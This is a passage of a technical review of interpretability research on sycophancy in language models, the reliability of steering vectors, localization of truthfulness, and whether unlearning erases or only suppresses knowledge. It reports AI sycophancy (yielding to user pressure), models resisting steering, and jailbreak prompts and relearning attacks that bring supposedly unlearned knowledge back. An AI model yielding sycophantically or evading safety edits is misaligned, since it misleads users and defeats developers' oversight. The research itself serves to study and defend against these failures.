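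In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the components behind yielding to pressure with those behind accepting evidence, in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, the two behaviors shared 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads and 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons, and their steering directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers measured both behaviors against a conversation with no second message. Anything the model does in response to *any* follow-up therefore counts as shared.

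The results of the training experiments are harder to dismiss. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure reduced yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected its mistakes after seeing evidence by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and correction improved both on three of four datasets in that model, but on only one of four in Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before training. Making the two steering directions orthogonal helped only modestly.

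The overlap is large but not total, and nobody has established how far a better edit could separate sycophancy from updating on reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues chose which weights to prune, they protected ordinary question answering but not this kind of updating. Adding examples of it to the protected set would be an obvious next test, since two-thirds of the weights were not shared.

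Another option is to leave the mechanism intact and control what reaches it. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) first ask the model to quote which parts of a prompt are mere pressure and which are relevant information. They then reduce attention to the first and increase attention to the second while the model answers, without having to search for special attention heads. With this method, Qwen3.5 9B followed unsupported pressure 6.0 percent of the time and updated on supplied information 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 and 58.2 percent for the strongest competing method. Replacing the quoted words with the same number of random ones cut the gap between updating and yielding from 54.1 points to 11.8, so the benefit depends on choosing the right words.

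This method still doesn't distinguish true information from false. In He and colleagues' benchmark, the conflicting passages are deliberately false, and a model scores well by following them. The method could therefore amplify a false claim that a user presents as a reference note.

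## When steering works

Steering can switch refusal on and off in many models, but steering the attention heads with the clearest signal for sycophancy barely changed that behavior in one Gemma model. The same procedure often works well on some behaviors and does little to others, and on some inputs it has the opposite of the intended effect.

### Agreement and separation

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict these differences. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or attitude. To build a steering vector, they ran the model on 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the answer that doesn't. They took the difference between the two residual streams at one layer for each question,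 then averaged the differences. They added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions and measured how much it raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other one.

On average, the vectors pushed the model in the intended direction, but on about a third of questions they made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

One predictor of success is directional agreement, which measures how well the individual differences line up with their average:

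directional agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, s)

Here Δᵢ is the difference for question i, s is the steering vector, and cos is cosine similarity. The table gives two worked examples, each with four two-dimensional differences of length 5.

| Question | Set that agrees | Cosine with average | Set that scatters | Cosine with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | (4, 3) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (4, −3) | 0.8 |
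| 3 | (5, 0) | 1.0 | (−3, 4) | −0.6 |
| 4 | (5, 0) | 1.0 | (−3, −4) | −0.6 |
| Average | (4.5, 0) | 0.9 | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 |

In the scattered set, the differences mostly cancel, so the steering vector is a ninth as long. Multiplying it by 9 would restore its length, but it would still point the wrong way for questions 3 and 4.

When all the differences have the same length, directional agreement equals the length of their average (the steering vector) divided by that length (here 4.5/5 and 0.5/5). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the same experiments, reports that lengths vary fairly little within a dataset, so agreement can be estimated from lengths alone. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable, so agreement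 was roughly 0.5 in the best cases and below 0.25 in the worst.

The other predictor is separability. Researchers project the activations onto the line through the two group averages and compute the discriminability index:

d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

The μ's and σ's are the averages and standard deviations of the two groups along the line. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d' is 1, and a random activation from the positive group would fall below a random one from the negative group about a quarter of the time, assuming the groups are bell-shaped.

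Braun and colleagues found that both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with how rarely it went the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, steering success had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with a signal-to-noise ratio closely related to d'. Either measure therefore accounts for about 40 to 67 percent of the variation in steering success. The correlations remained between 0.65 and 0.74 after controls for layer or dataset.

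To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the average difference matched that direction (a correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active at the same time. The measures therefore seem to indicate whether averaging has found the right direction.

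Part of the correlation with effect size may arise because Braun and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so behaviors with scattered differences were steered less strongly. The correlation with wrong-way steering is better evidence because that outcome depends mainly on the vector's direction.

Directional agreement is also a poor target to optimize. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the prompts used to build the vectors, agreement rose sharply, but steering did not clearly improve. The same instruction preceded every positive prompt, so it presumably added a similar component to every difference, even if that component had little to do with the behavior. Agreement is more useful for comparing behaviors under one type of prompt than for choosing between prompts.

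### Truthfulness at chosen and random heads

These measures concern directions, but many researchers instead look for a few components, steer them, and treat success as evidence that the behavior is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that inference on a well-known result from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who had reported that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made it more truthful and that steering all the heads did no better.

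Wang and Veitch first repeated the original procedure on Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned version of Llama. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered the model by adding to each selected head's output the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. They scored replies for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model could otherwise score well by declining to answer. For comparison, they also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

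This is weaker evidence for localization than it looks, because the procedure uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head with a poor probe also tends to give a noisy vector, so steering there may fail because the vector is bad, even if the head would be a good place to intervene.

To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for the best edit they could find at each set of heads. They trained the edit to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. At each layer, it adds this to the residual stream:

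(a·o)Wb

Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream, and a and b are learned vectors. The entries of b are zero except at the chosen heads, so the edit can write only through those heads. The dot product a·o determines how strongly the edit writes.

With this method, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the same kind of edit across all heads. Random sets of 16 often worked just as well. The researchers also tested 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that were as effective on their own, none of which had a particularly accurate probe. If that proportion holds across the model, roughly 200 heads would each work alone, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

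The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, but had no clear advantage in controlling what the model wrote.

In the single-head experiment, only b is restricted to the chosen head, while a can read the output of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore depend on the output of the others. The experiment shows that many individual heads can be used to write a correction, but it is weaker evidence about how widely the model's own signal for truth is spread.

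As in fact editing, a successful edit proves little about where a behavior is computed, because the edit can override a computation that happens elsewhere. In the toy model of refusal, a researcher could make the model refuse harmless requests by editing an eleventh head to write 2.5 along r, even though that head had no part in refusal before.

A successful edit shows that editing that location can change the behavior. The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* contrasts this nearly empty claim with a much stronger one, that the location is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few attention heads depends on the stronger claim. At a minimum, the best edit at the chosen location should work better than the best edit at a random one.

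Patching inserts only activations that the model produced on another input, so it is much less able than steering to create a new mechanism. In the sycophancy experiments, patching random heads had very little effect.

### Directions predict better than components

Other work also casts doubt on choosing components by how well they separate two classes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered attention heads to try to make a model's reasoning more accurate. Heads with well-separated activations had no consistent advantage over random ones on 512 test problems. However, steering did not reliably improve the answers, and reversing the direction did not reliably reverse the effect, so the choice of heads could not be expected to make much difference.

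Like the toy model, real models can spread a behavior over many components but few directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied how a model updates a stored state in two algebraic tasks. In both, editing one or two directions out of 3,584 redirected the later computation. In one task, blocking a single attention connection removed 94 percent of the effect. In the other, four connections together accounted for about 69 percent, but no single component accounted for more than 24 percent, so a search for one decisive component would have failed.

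Whether a behavior has a coherent direction seems to predict steering success better than whether it is concentrated in a few components. Directional agreement and separability predict success across dozens of behaviors, whereas the apparent importance of particular heads can disappear once researchers optimize the edit. None of these experiments compares both predictors on the same behaviors, so nobody knows how large the difference is.

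Steering can fail even when researchers have found a clear direction. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined mathematical errors in which models write a plus sign instead of a minus sign, or the reverse. In all five models, the choice of sign depended on a single direction in identifiable late layers, but the same intervention worked in 4 percent of cases in one model and 93 percent in another. The paper attributes the gap partly to redundant components that write the same signal and to later layers that restore it, much as in self-repair. The direction also represented "minus" rather than "wrong sign", so it could not be used by itself to identify which signs needed changing.

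Successful steering doesn't show which direction the model itself uses, either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on the output. If adding a vector n barely changes what the model writes, then a steering vector r and the sum r + n will steer it almost identically, even though they may point in quite different directions. This fits the finding that many directions can control refusal.

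### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering competes with simpler ways of changing a model's behavior, such as asking it to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that Gemma 2 models had to include in their answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

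The table also shows how well some methods detect a concept in text. Detection scores are AUROC values.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (small trained additions to weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
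| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest on steering, about four times as high as difference-in-means vectors. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. A direction that separates two classes well can still steer poorly, so separability is useful for predicting steering only among directions found by the same method.

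AxBench probably understates how well steering works on a behavior like refusal. It tests tasks such as making a model mention a bridge while explaining something else, without losing fluency or relevance. A model already refuses some requests and answers others, so steering refusal only requires making one of those responses more likely.

Better training has narrowed the gap. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained adapter that shifts activations scored 0.867 on AxBench's concepts, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. Both scores come from the smaller Gemma model with newly tuned settings, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steering trained to imitate a prompt's effect on activations beat both prompting and LoRA on the benchmark, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Much of early steering's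 weakness therefore seems to come from how researchers chose the vector.

### Effects on other behaviors

AxBench's score covers little beyond relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The overall measure weights eleven kinds of damage equally, which is somewhat arbitrary. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering.

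The damage was worse on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues built the vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the smaller Gemma model, all as changes on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR is the method that imitates prompting.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English → other languages | Loss of fluency, English → other languages |
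|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The difference-in-means vector added the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the outputs lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss this loss.

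Weak steering sometimes had the side effect of raising scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. If any small disturbance could have raised the scores, reversing the vector would not have mattered. The steered concepts therefore probably overlap with what those tests measure.

Some sparse autoencoder features may be hard to steer partly because the dictionary is crowded. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with close neighbors in the dictionary are harder to steer. The correlation was −0.49 in the model and layer where the relationship was strongest.

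### When the vector is gone, and when the model resists it

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it lasts only while someone keeps adding the vector. After they stop, text the model generated while steered stays in its context and can still affect later tokens. Steering suits a developer who runs the model on its own servers and wants a change that is easy to reverse. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the vector. A developer could build a constant vector into the released model as extra weights, but users could then remove it or train the model to counteract it.

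Models sometimes recover while the steering vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was turned up. It began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

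Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. The four smaller models recovered less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track whenever it detected that it was drifting raised its recovery rate to 14.8 percent.

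The model need not detect the added vector to restart its answer, because reading its own irrelevant text is apparently enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's attempts succeeded, compared with about 50 percent under steering.

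Why the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening, 30.4 when it continued from a relevant opening of matching length, and 54.5 when it naturally followed a restart. Relevant text in the context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that counteracts the vector.

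The mechanism behind these restarts seems fairly diffuse. The researchers found 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction, but ablating all of them lowered the recovery rate only from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Ablating random features did not lower it.

A recovery rate of 3.8 percent is a small problem for steering, but it may be an underestimate because it counts only open restarts. Larger models may resist more. McKenzie and colleagues cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that steering vectors became less effective as models grew. This resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken a developer's attempt to make the model safer. The experiments so far have used irrelevant topics, which make the disturbance obvious in the text. A model steered toward honesty or away from flattery may produce nothing that looks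 like a mistake, so it may not restart.

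## Whether unlearning must hit the weights that store the knowledge

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer who wants to release a model without some dangerous or private piece of knowledge has to edit them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". Unlearning could erase the fact by reducing those five contributions to zero, or suppress it by training layer 12 to subtract 5. Either way the total is 0, and the model stops answering "Seattle". But if the fact is only suppressed, those five layers still raise the score, and anything that weakens layer 12's new response, such as an unusual prompt or further training, can bring the answer back.

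The usual unlearning methods don't specify which of these should happen. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the answers in the forget set less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget answers as the losing side of a preference comparison, and its updates weaken once those answers are unlikely. All three methods optimize only the model's output, so any weights that produce the right output satisfy them.

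### The vectors that encode a concept

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) converted the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream into token scores, then looked for vectors whose top tokens all related to a single concept. One vector in Llama 2 7B Chat gives high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about the concept much more than its answers about other things. That left 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo 7B.

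They then unlearned each concept with several methods and checked how much its vector had changed. The table shows some results for Llama. The first column is the overlap between the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The other two measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
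|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damaging the concept vector directly | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The fine-tuning methods drastically changed the model's answers but barely changed the vectors. Restricting NPO to the matrices that contain these vectors made no difference. Hong and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

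An almost unchanged vector is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Fine-tuning billions of weights usually moves each one only slightly, and a method could disable a concept by changing when its neuron fires instead of changing the vector it outputs. There was some sign of this on ordinary questions about ten concepts, where the average activity of the concept neurons fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after a preference method. Two jailbreak prompts raised it again, to about 3.1 and 2.1. But the same prompts raised it by a similar amount in the original model, so they seem to strengthen the concept in general rather than specifically undo the unlearning.

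The jailbreak results are more convincing. With suitable settings, damaging the concept vector in Llama kept scores for jailbroken answers about the concept below 0.05, while scores for answers about other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. No fine-tuning method did both. This is a favorable case for erasure, since Hong and colleagues chose concepts that have their own vectors. Many concepts may not have one, and even the chosen concepts are probably stored elsewhere too, because damaging the vector alone left much of the model's knowledge of them in place.

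Other work also suggests that it is easier to stop a model from stating what it knows than to remove the knowledge. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones. Word-for-word recall of the forget set faded before the underlying knowledge did. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the part of a model that turns activations into words can hide an answer almost completely, even if the activations before it still represent that answer.

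### Training the lookup layers

If silencing happens late in the model, training the earlier parts that retrieve a fact should work better. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, mostly using facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and selected the early MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest (layers 2 to 7 or 2 to 8). These layers look up the fact, and later layers extract the answer.

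They compared this selection with parts chosen by their effect on the output, using causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching. The table shows the results of trying to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. The forget column is for prompts worded like the training prompts, and the next column is for multiple-choice questions about the sport. All figures are percentages.

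| Parts trained | Forget set, same wording | Forget set, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| All parts | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching was used to choose which weights to edit, the model still got three-quarters of the supposedly forgotten answers right once the question changed format, although the unlearning had looked perfect in the original format. Editing the lookup layers worked much better, and it still did in a separate experiment that used weight masks to compare edits of equal size.

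They also tested whether the knowledge would return. They edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained the models on the true sports of half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so recovery suggests that the original knowledge was still there. Recovery reached 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Before retraining, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

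This is good evidence against editing the parts with the largest effect on the output. In one set of edits, attribution patching had selected 60 percent of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9 percent of those in the lookup MLPs, so the edits mostly trained the model to stop outputting facts it still retrieved. The evidence for singling out the lookup layers is weaker. In the relearning test, training all parts, all MLP layers or even random parts was competitive with training the lookup layers. The relearning results also come from a single task. On a broader set of facts, no version of the edited models regained more than 7 percent, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

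The lookup layers are also a very broad target, containing 1.1 billion weights for one set of edits. Guo and colleagues therefore show that the stage of processing matters, but not that unlearning requires finding the particular weights that store a fact.

### Planting facts in a known tenth of the vectors

Comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree. As in the earlier tests on memorized text, researchers can instead plant new facts in weights chosen beforehand, so that the correct location is known.

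Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which served as the forget set. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose 10 percent of the MLP value vectors at random (these are the fixed vectors that neurons write) and train only those on the forget set.
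3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors (the oracle) or a different random 10 percent.

If unlearning has to change the weights that store the knowledge, the oracle should do much better. To compare the two, the researchers measured how much of an answer a model can complete unaided. A model that needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the other eight scores 0.8. Unlearning should lower the score on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set, but lowering the first usually lowers the second too. The researchers traced this trade-off by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the model loses less of the knowledge it should keep for a given amount of forgetting.

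| Unlearning method | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Pushing activations in a random direction | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The average areas never differ by more than 0.007, and the oracle does better in four of the eight comparisons. The second measure is how well the model has forgotten by the time it loses 5 percent of its general usefulness. The differences aren't statistically significant on either measure, with all 16 p-values above 0.3. A large p-value alone doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, but on the first measure the differences are also too small to matter in practice.

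One possible explanation is that these methods give the optimizer too little guidance to exploit the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore gave it a more direct target, training the chosen vectors to make every MLP layer's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

A layer's output is a sum over thousands of neurons, so one neuron can cancel another's contribution. Suppose neuron A adds 2 toward the answer to be forgotten, and neuron B, which fires on the same question, is trained to add −2. The layer's output is then the same as if A did not store the fact, although A has not changed. When a tenth of all the vectors can be edited, many such cancellations are possible.

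The study also tested three existing ways of choosing which vectors to change. In the main comparison, all three gave a worse trade-off than choosing vectors at random.

### Personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) also planted knowledge, but at the level of individual weights and during continued pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The data described 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's own 5 percent of the weights, chosen at random after excluding a few components, such as the last two layers. Ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change any weight. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models memorized too little to be useful.

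Three groups formed the forget set, and three formed the retain set. The researchers then tested AlphaEdit, the editing method described earlier, and two unlearning methods, SimNPO and MemFlex. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that can change the whole model. MemFlex uses gradients to find the modules where the knowledge to forget differs most from the knowledge to keep, and trains only those modules. As an oracle for comparison, the researchers also ran gradient difference on exactly the weights that held the forget set.

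The main measure, a localization score, is the AUROC used earlier for deception probes, applied here to weights. It is the probability that a random weight from the planted forget region shows a stronger sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it, with ties counting as half. The sign could be, for example, a larger change or a clearer reversal of the change that planting caused. SimNPO's score of 0.515 means that picking the weight with the stronger sign would identify the planted one 515 times in 1,000. The oracle's score of 0.915 is probably below 1 because some planted weights didn't move. If the score were based only on the size of each change, and 83 percent of the planted weights had moved, it would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

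The table shows the results for email addresses. The two middle columns give the percentage of an address's tokens that the model still predicted correctly after unlearning.

| Method | Localization score, 1B | Tokens recalled, 1B | Tokens recalled, 7B | Change in general knowledge, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
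| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the data. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and asked it about the 100 people in the forget set, with 200 attempts. They counted a person as leaked if the right address appeared even once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

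The numerical fields complicate this result. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, although its localization scores were no higher than for email addresses (0.512 to 0.516 across all fields and both models). After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, but MemFlex was unusually robust only in that setting. A method can therefore resist this attack without a high localization score. However, the attack is fairly mild, and a stronger one might reveal a difference between SimNPO and the oracle on numbers too.

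SimNPO's extra leaks of email addresses may be due to weaker unlearning before the attack rather than poor targeting. At that stage, the 1B model still recalled 17.7 percent of the email address tokens after SimNPO, compared with 1.6 percent after the oracle. For phone numbers, it recalled 1.7 percent after SimNPO and 6.3 percent after the oracle. MemFlex is a better example of silencing because, in the 7B model, it matched the oracle on email addresses before the attack but not afterwards.

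### How the results fit together

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the right location, while Boglioni and colleagues found a large one. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, but never tried to bring the forgotten answers back. Boglioni and colleagues did try, and the leaks they found come from that test. Both results can hold if many parts of a model can suppress an answer but erasing it durably requires changing the weights that store it. In the example of neurons A and B, the wrong vectors pass every test of the model's current output, but further training that disturbs B would expose what A still writes.

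The localization score is an imperfect guide to which of these has happened, because it measures how selective a change is, not how much of the stored knowledge it reaches. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 150 of them store the forget set:

| What unlearning changes | Storing weights reached | Localization score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 weights equally | 150 | 0.5 |
| 100 random weights | about 15 | 0.5 |
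| Only the 150 storing weights | 150 | 1.0 |

The first two methods get the same score, but the second leaves nine-tenths of the weights that store the knowledge unchanged. SimNPO and MemFlex may differ mainly in the same way. SimNPO can change nearly all of the model's weights, including every planted one, which would explain both why its forgetting is relatively durable and why it lowers the 7B model's general knowledge score by 25 to 31 points. MemFlex trains only a few modules, so it can't change most of the planted weights, which are scattered at random through the model. On this reading, durable forgetting requires changing the weights that store the knowledge, and selectivity mainly limits the damage to everything else.

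Guo and colleagues' results mostly fit too. Training all parts of the model, or all of its MLP layers, includes the lookup layers, and both approaches resisted relearning fairly well. Choosing parts by their effect on the output often left those layers out, and the knowledge came back. Training randomly chosen parts also worked well, which fits less well unless the random selections happened to include enough of the lookup layers.

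This explanation still lacks a direct test. In *LACUNA*, the oracle differs from the competing methods in both its algorithm and the weights it edits, and the study did not run gradient difference on an equal number of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues had the right pair of models but did not try to make the forgotten answers resurface. Running the resurfacing attack on models like theirs would settle much of the question with little effort.

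Later work supports Lee and colleagues on the trade-off. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts in Qwen2.5 7B through known parts of the model. Their localization method distinguished the right part from the wrong one almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Yet changing the part that stored the fact worked better than changing the other part for only 17 of 36 facts, about the rate expected by chance. Training a small adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, so where they planted the fact hardly mattered. In another experiment, on data about invented authors, random selection came within 0.01 of Qian and colleagues' own method, closer than seven of the nine other selection rules. They too scored forgetting minus collateral damage, and they did not test whether the facts returned.

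If location has little effect on the trade-off, the trade-off may depend on how much structure the forgotten and retained knowledge share. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia so that their representations of biology were separated from those of other subjects to different degrees. They then unlearned biology in each model, using the same data and algorithms. Under two of the three algorithms, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the least separated model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error bars overlapped.

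This is fairly direct evidence that separability makes unlearning easier. But the training procedure separated biology knowledge by steering it into a small set of heads and neurons, so the models differ in both how localized and how entangled that knowledge is. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary entanglement alone. The unlearning algorithms received no information about where the biology knowledge was, so any benefit from localization could not have come from deliberate targeting.

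### What planted knowledge cannot show

Planted facts have a known location because the experimenters prevented them from spreading. In ordinary training, each step can change every weight, and a well-known fact appears in thousands of documents. The evidence on factual recall suggests that such facts spread over many neurons and often have backup routes. If so, there may be no small set of weights to target, and changing all the weights that store a fact could mean changing much of the model. Boglioni and colleagues accept that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to ordinarily trained models.

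The planted weights in *LACUNA* are also in unnatural locations, scattered at random with no relation to layers, heads or neurons. Any method that selects whole components will therefore get a low localization score, even if it would find the lookup layers for a natural fact. The low scores show that existing methods don't find randomly scattered weights, which is less worrying than missing a real structure would be.

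Planted facts are also unusually easy to separate from a model's other knowledge. An invented person's phone number supports nothing else the model knows, and a version of the model exists that never learned it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) shows formally that restoring such a version removes fine-tuned knowledge without losing any retained knowledge, while under the paper's assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always causes some loss of retained knowledge. In the paper's experiments on models that handle both images and text, pretrained knowledge also disappeared more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

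Removing knowledge of pathogens from a model is a harder case because much of that knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology, and no earlier version of the model has all the biology without the dangerous knowledge. Nobody knows which weights store the dangerous knowledge, so a developer cannot check whether unlearning changed the right ones, but can test whether attacks bring the knowledge back.

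## How removed knowledge and behavior come back

Like a behavior, an edit can be concentrated or diffuse, and the two need not match. In the earlier "Seattle" example, the knowledge is spread over five layers, but training layer 12 to subtract 5 hides it by changing only that layer. Training 1,000 neurons to subtract 0.005 each is a diffuse edit with the same effect, and no single neuron looks much different afterward.

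The diffuse edit can be as easy to undo as the concentrated one. If the 1,000 neurons all fire on the same signal, one change that blocks the signal silences them all. The training that makes this change need not mention Seattle, because the model still has the answer. A good test of unlearning therefore checks whether the model can recover the answer without being given it.

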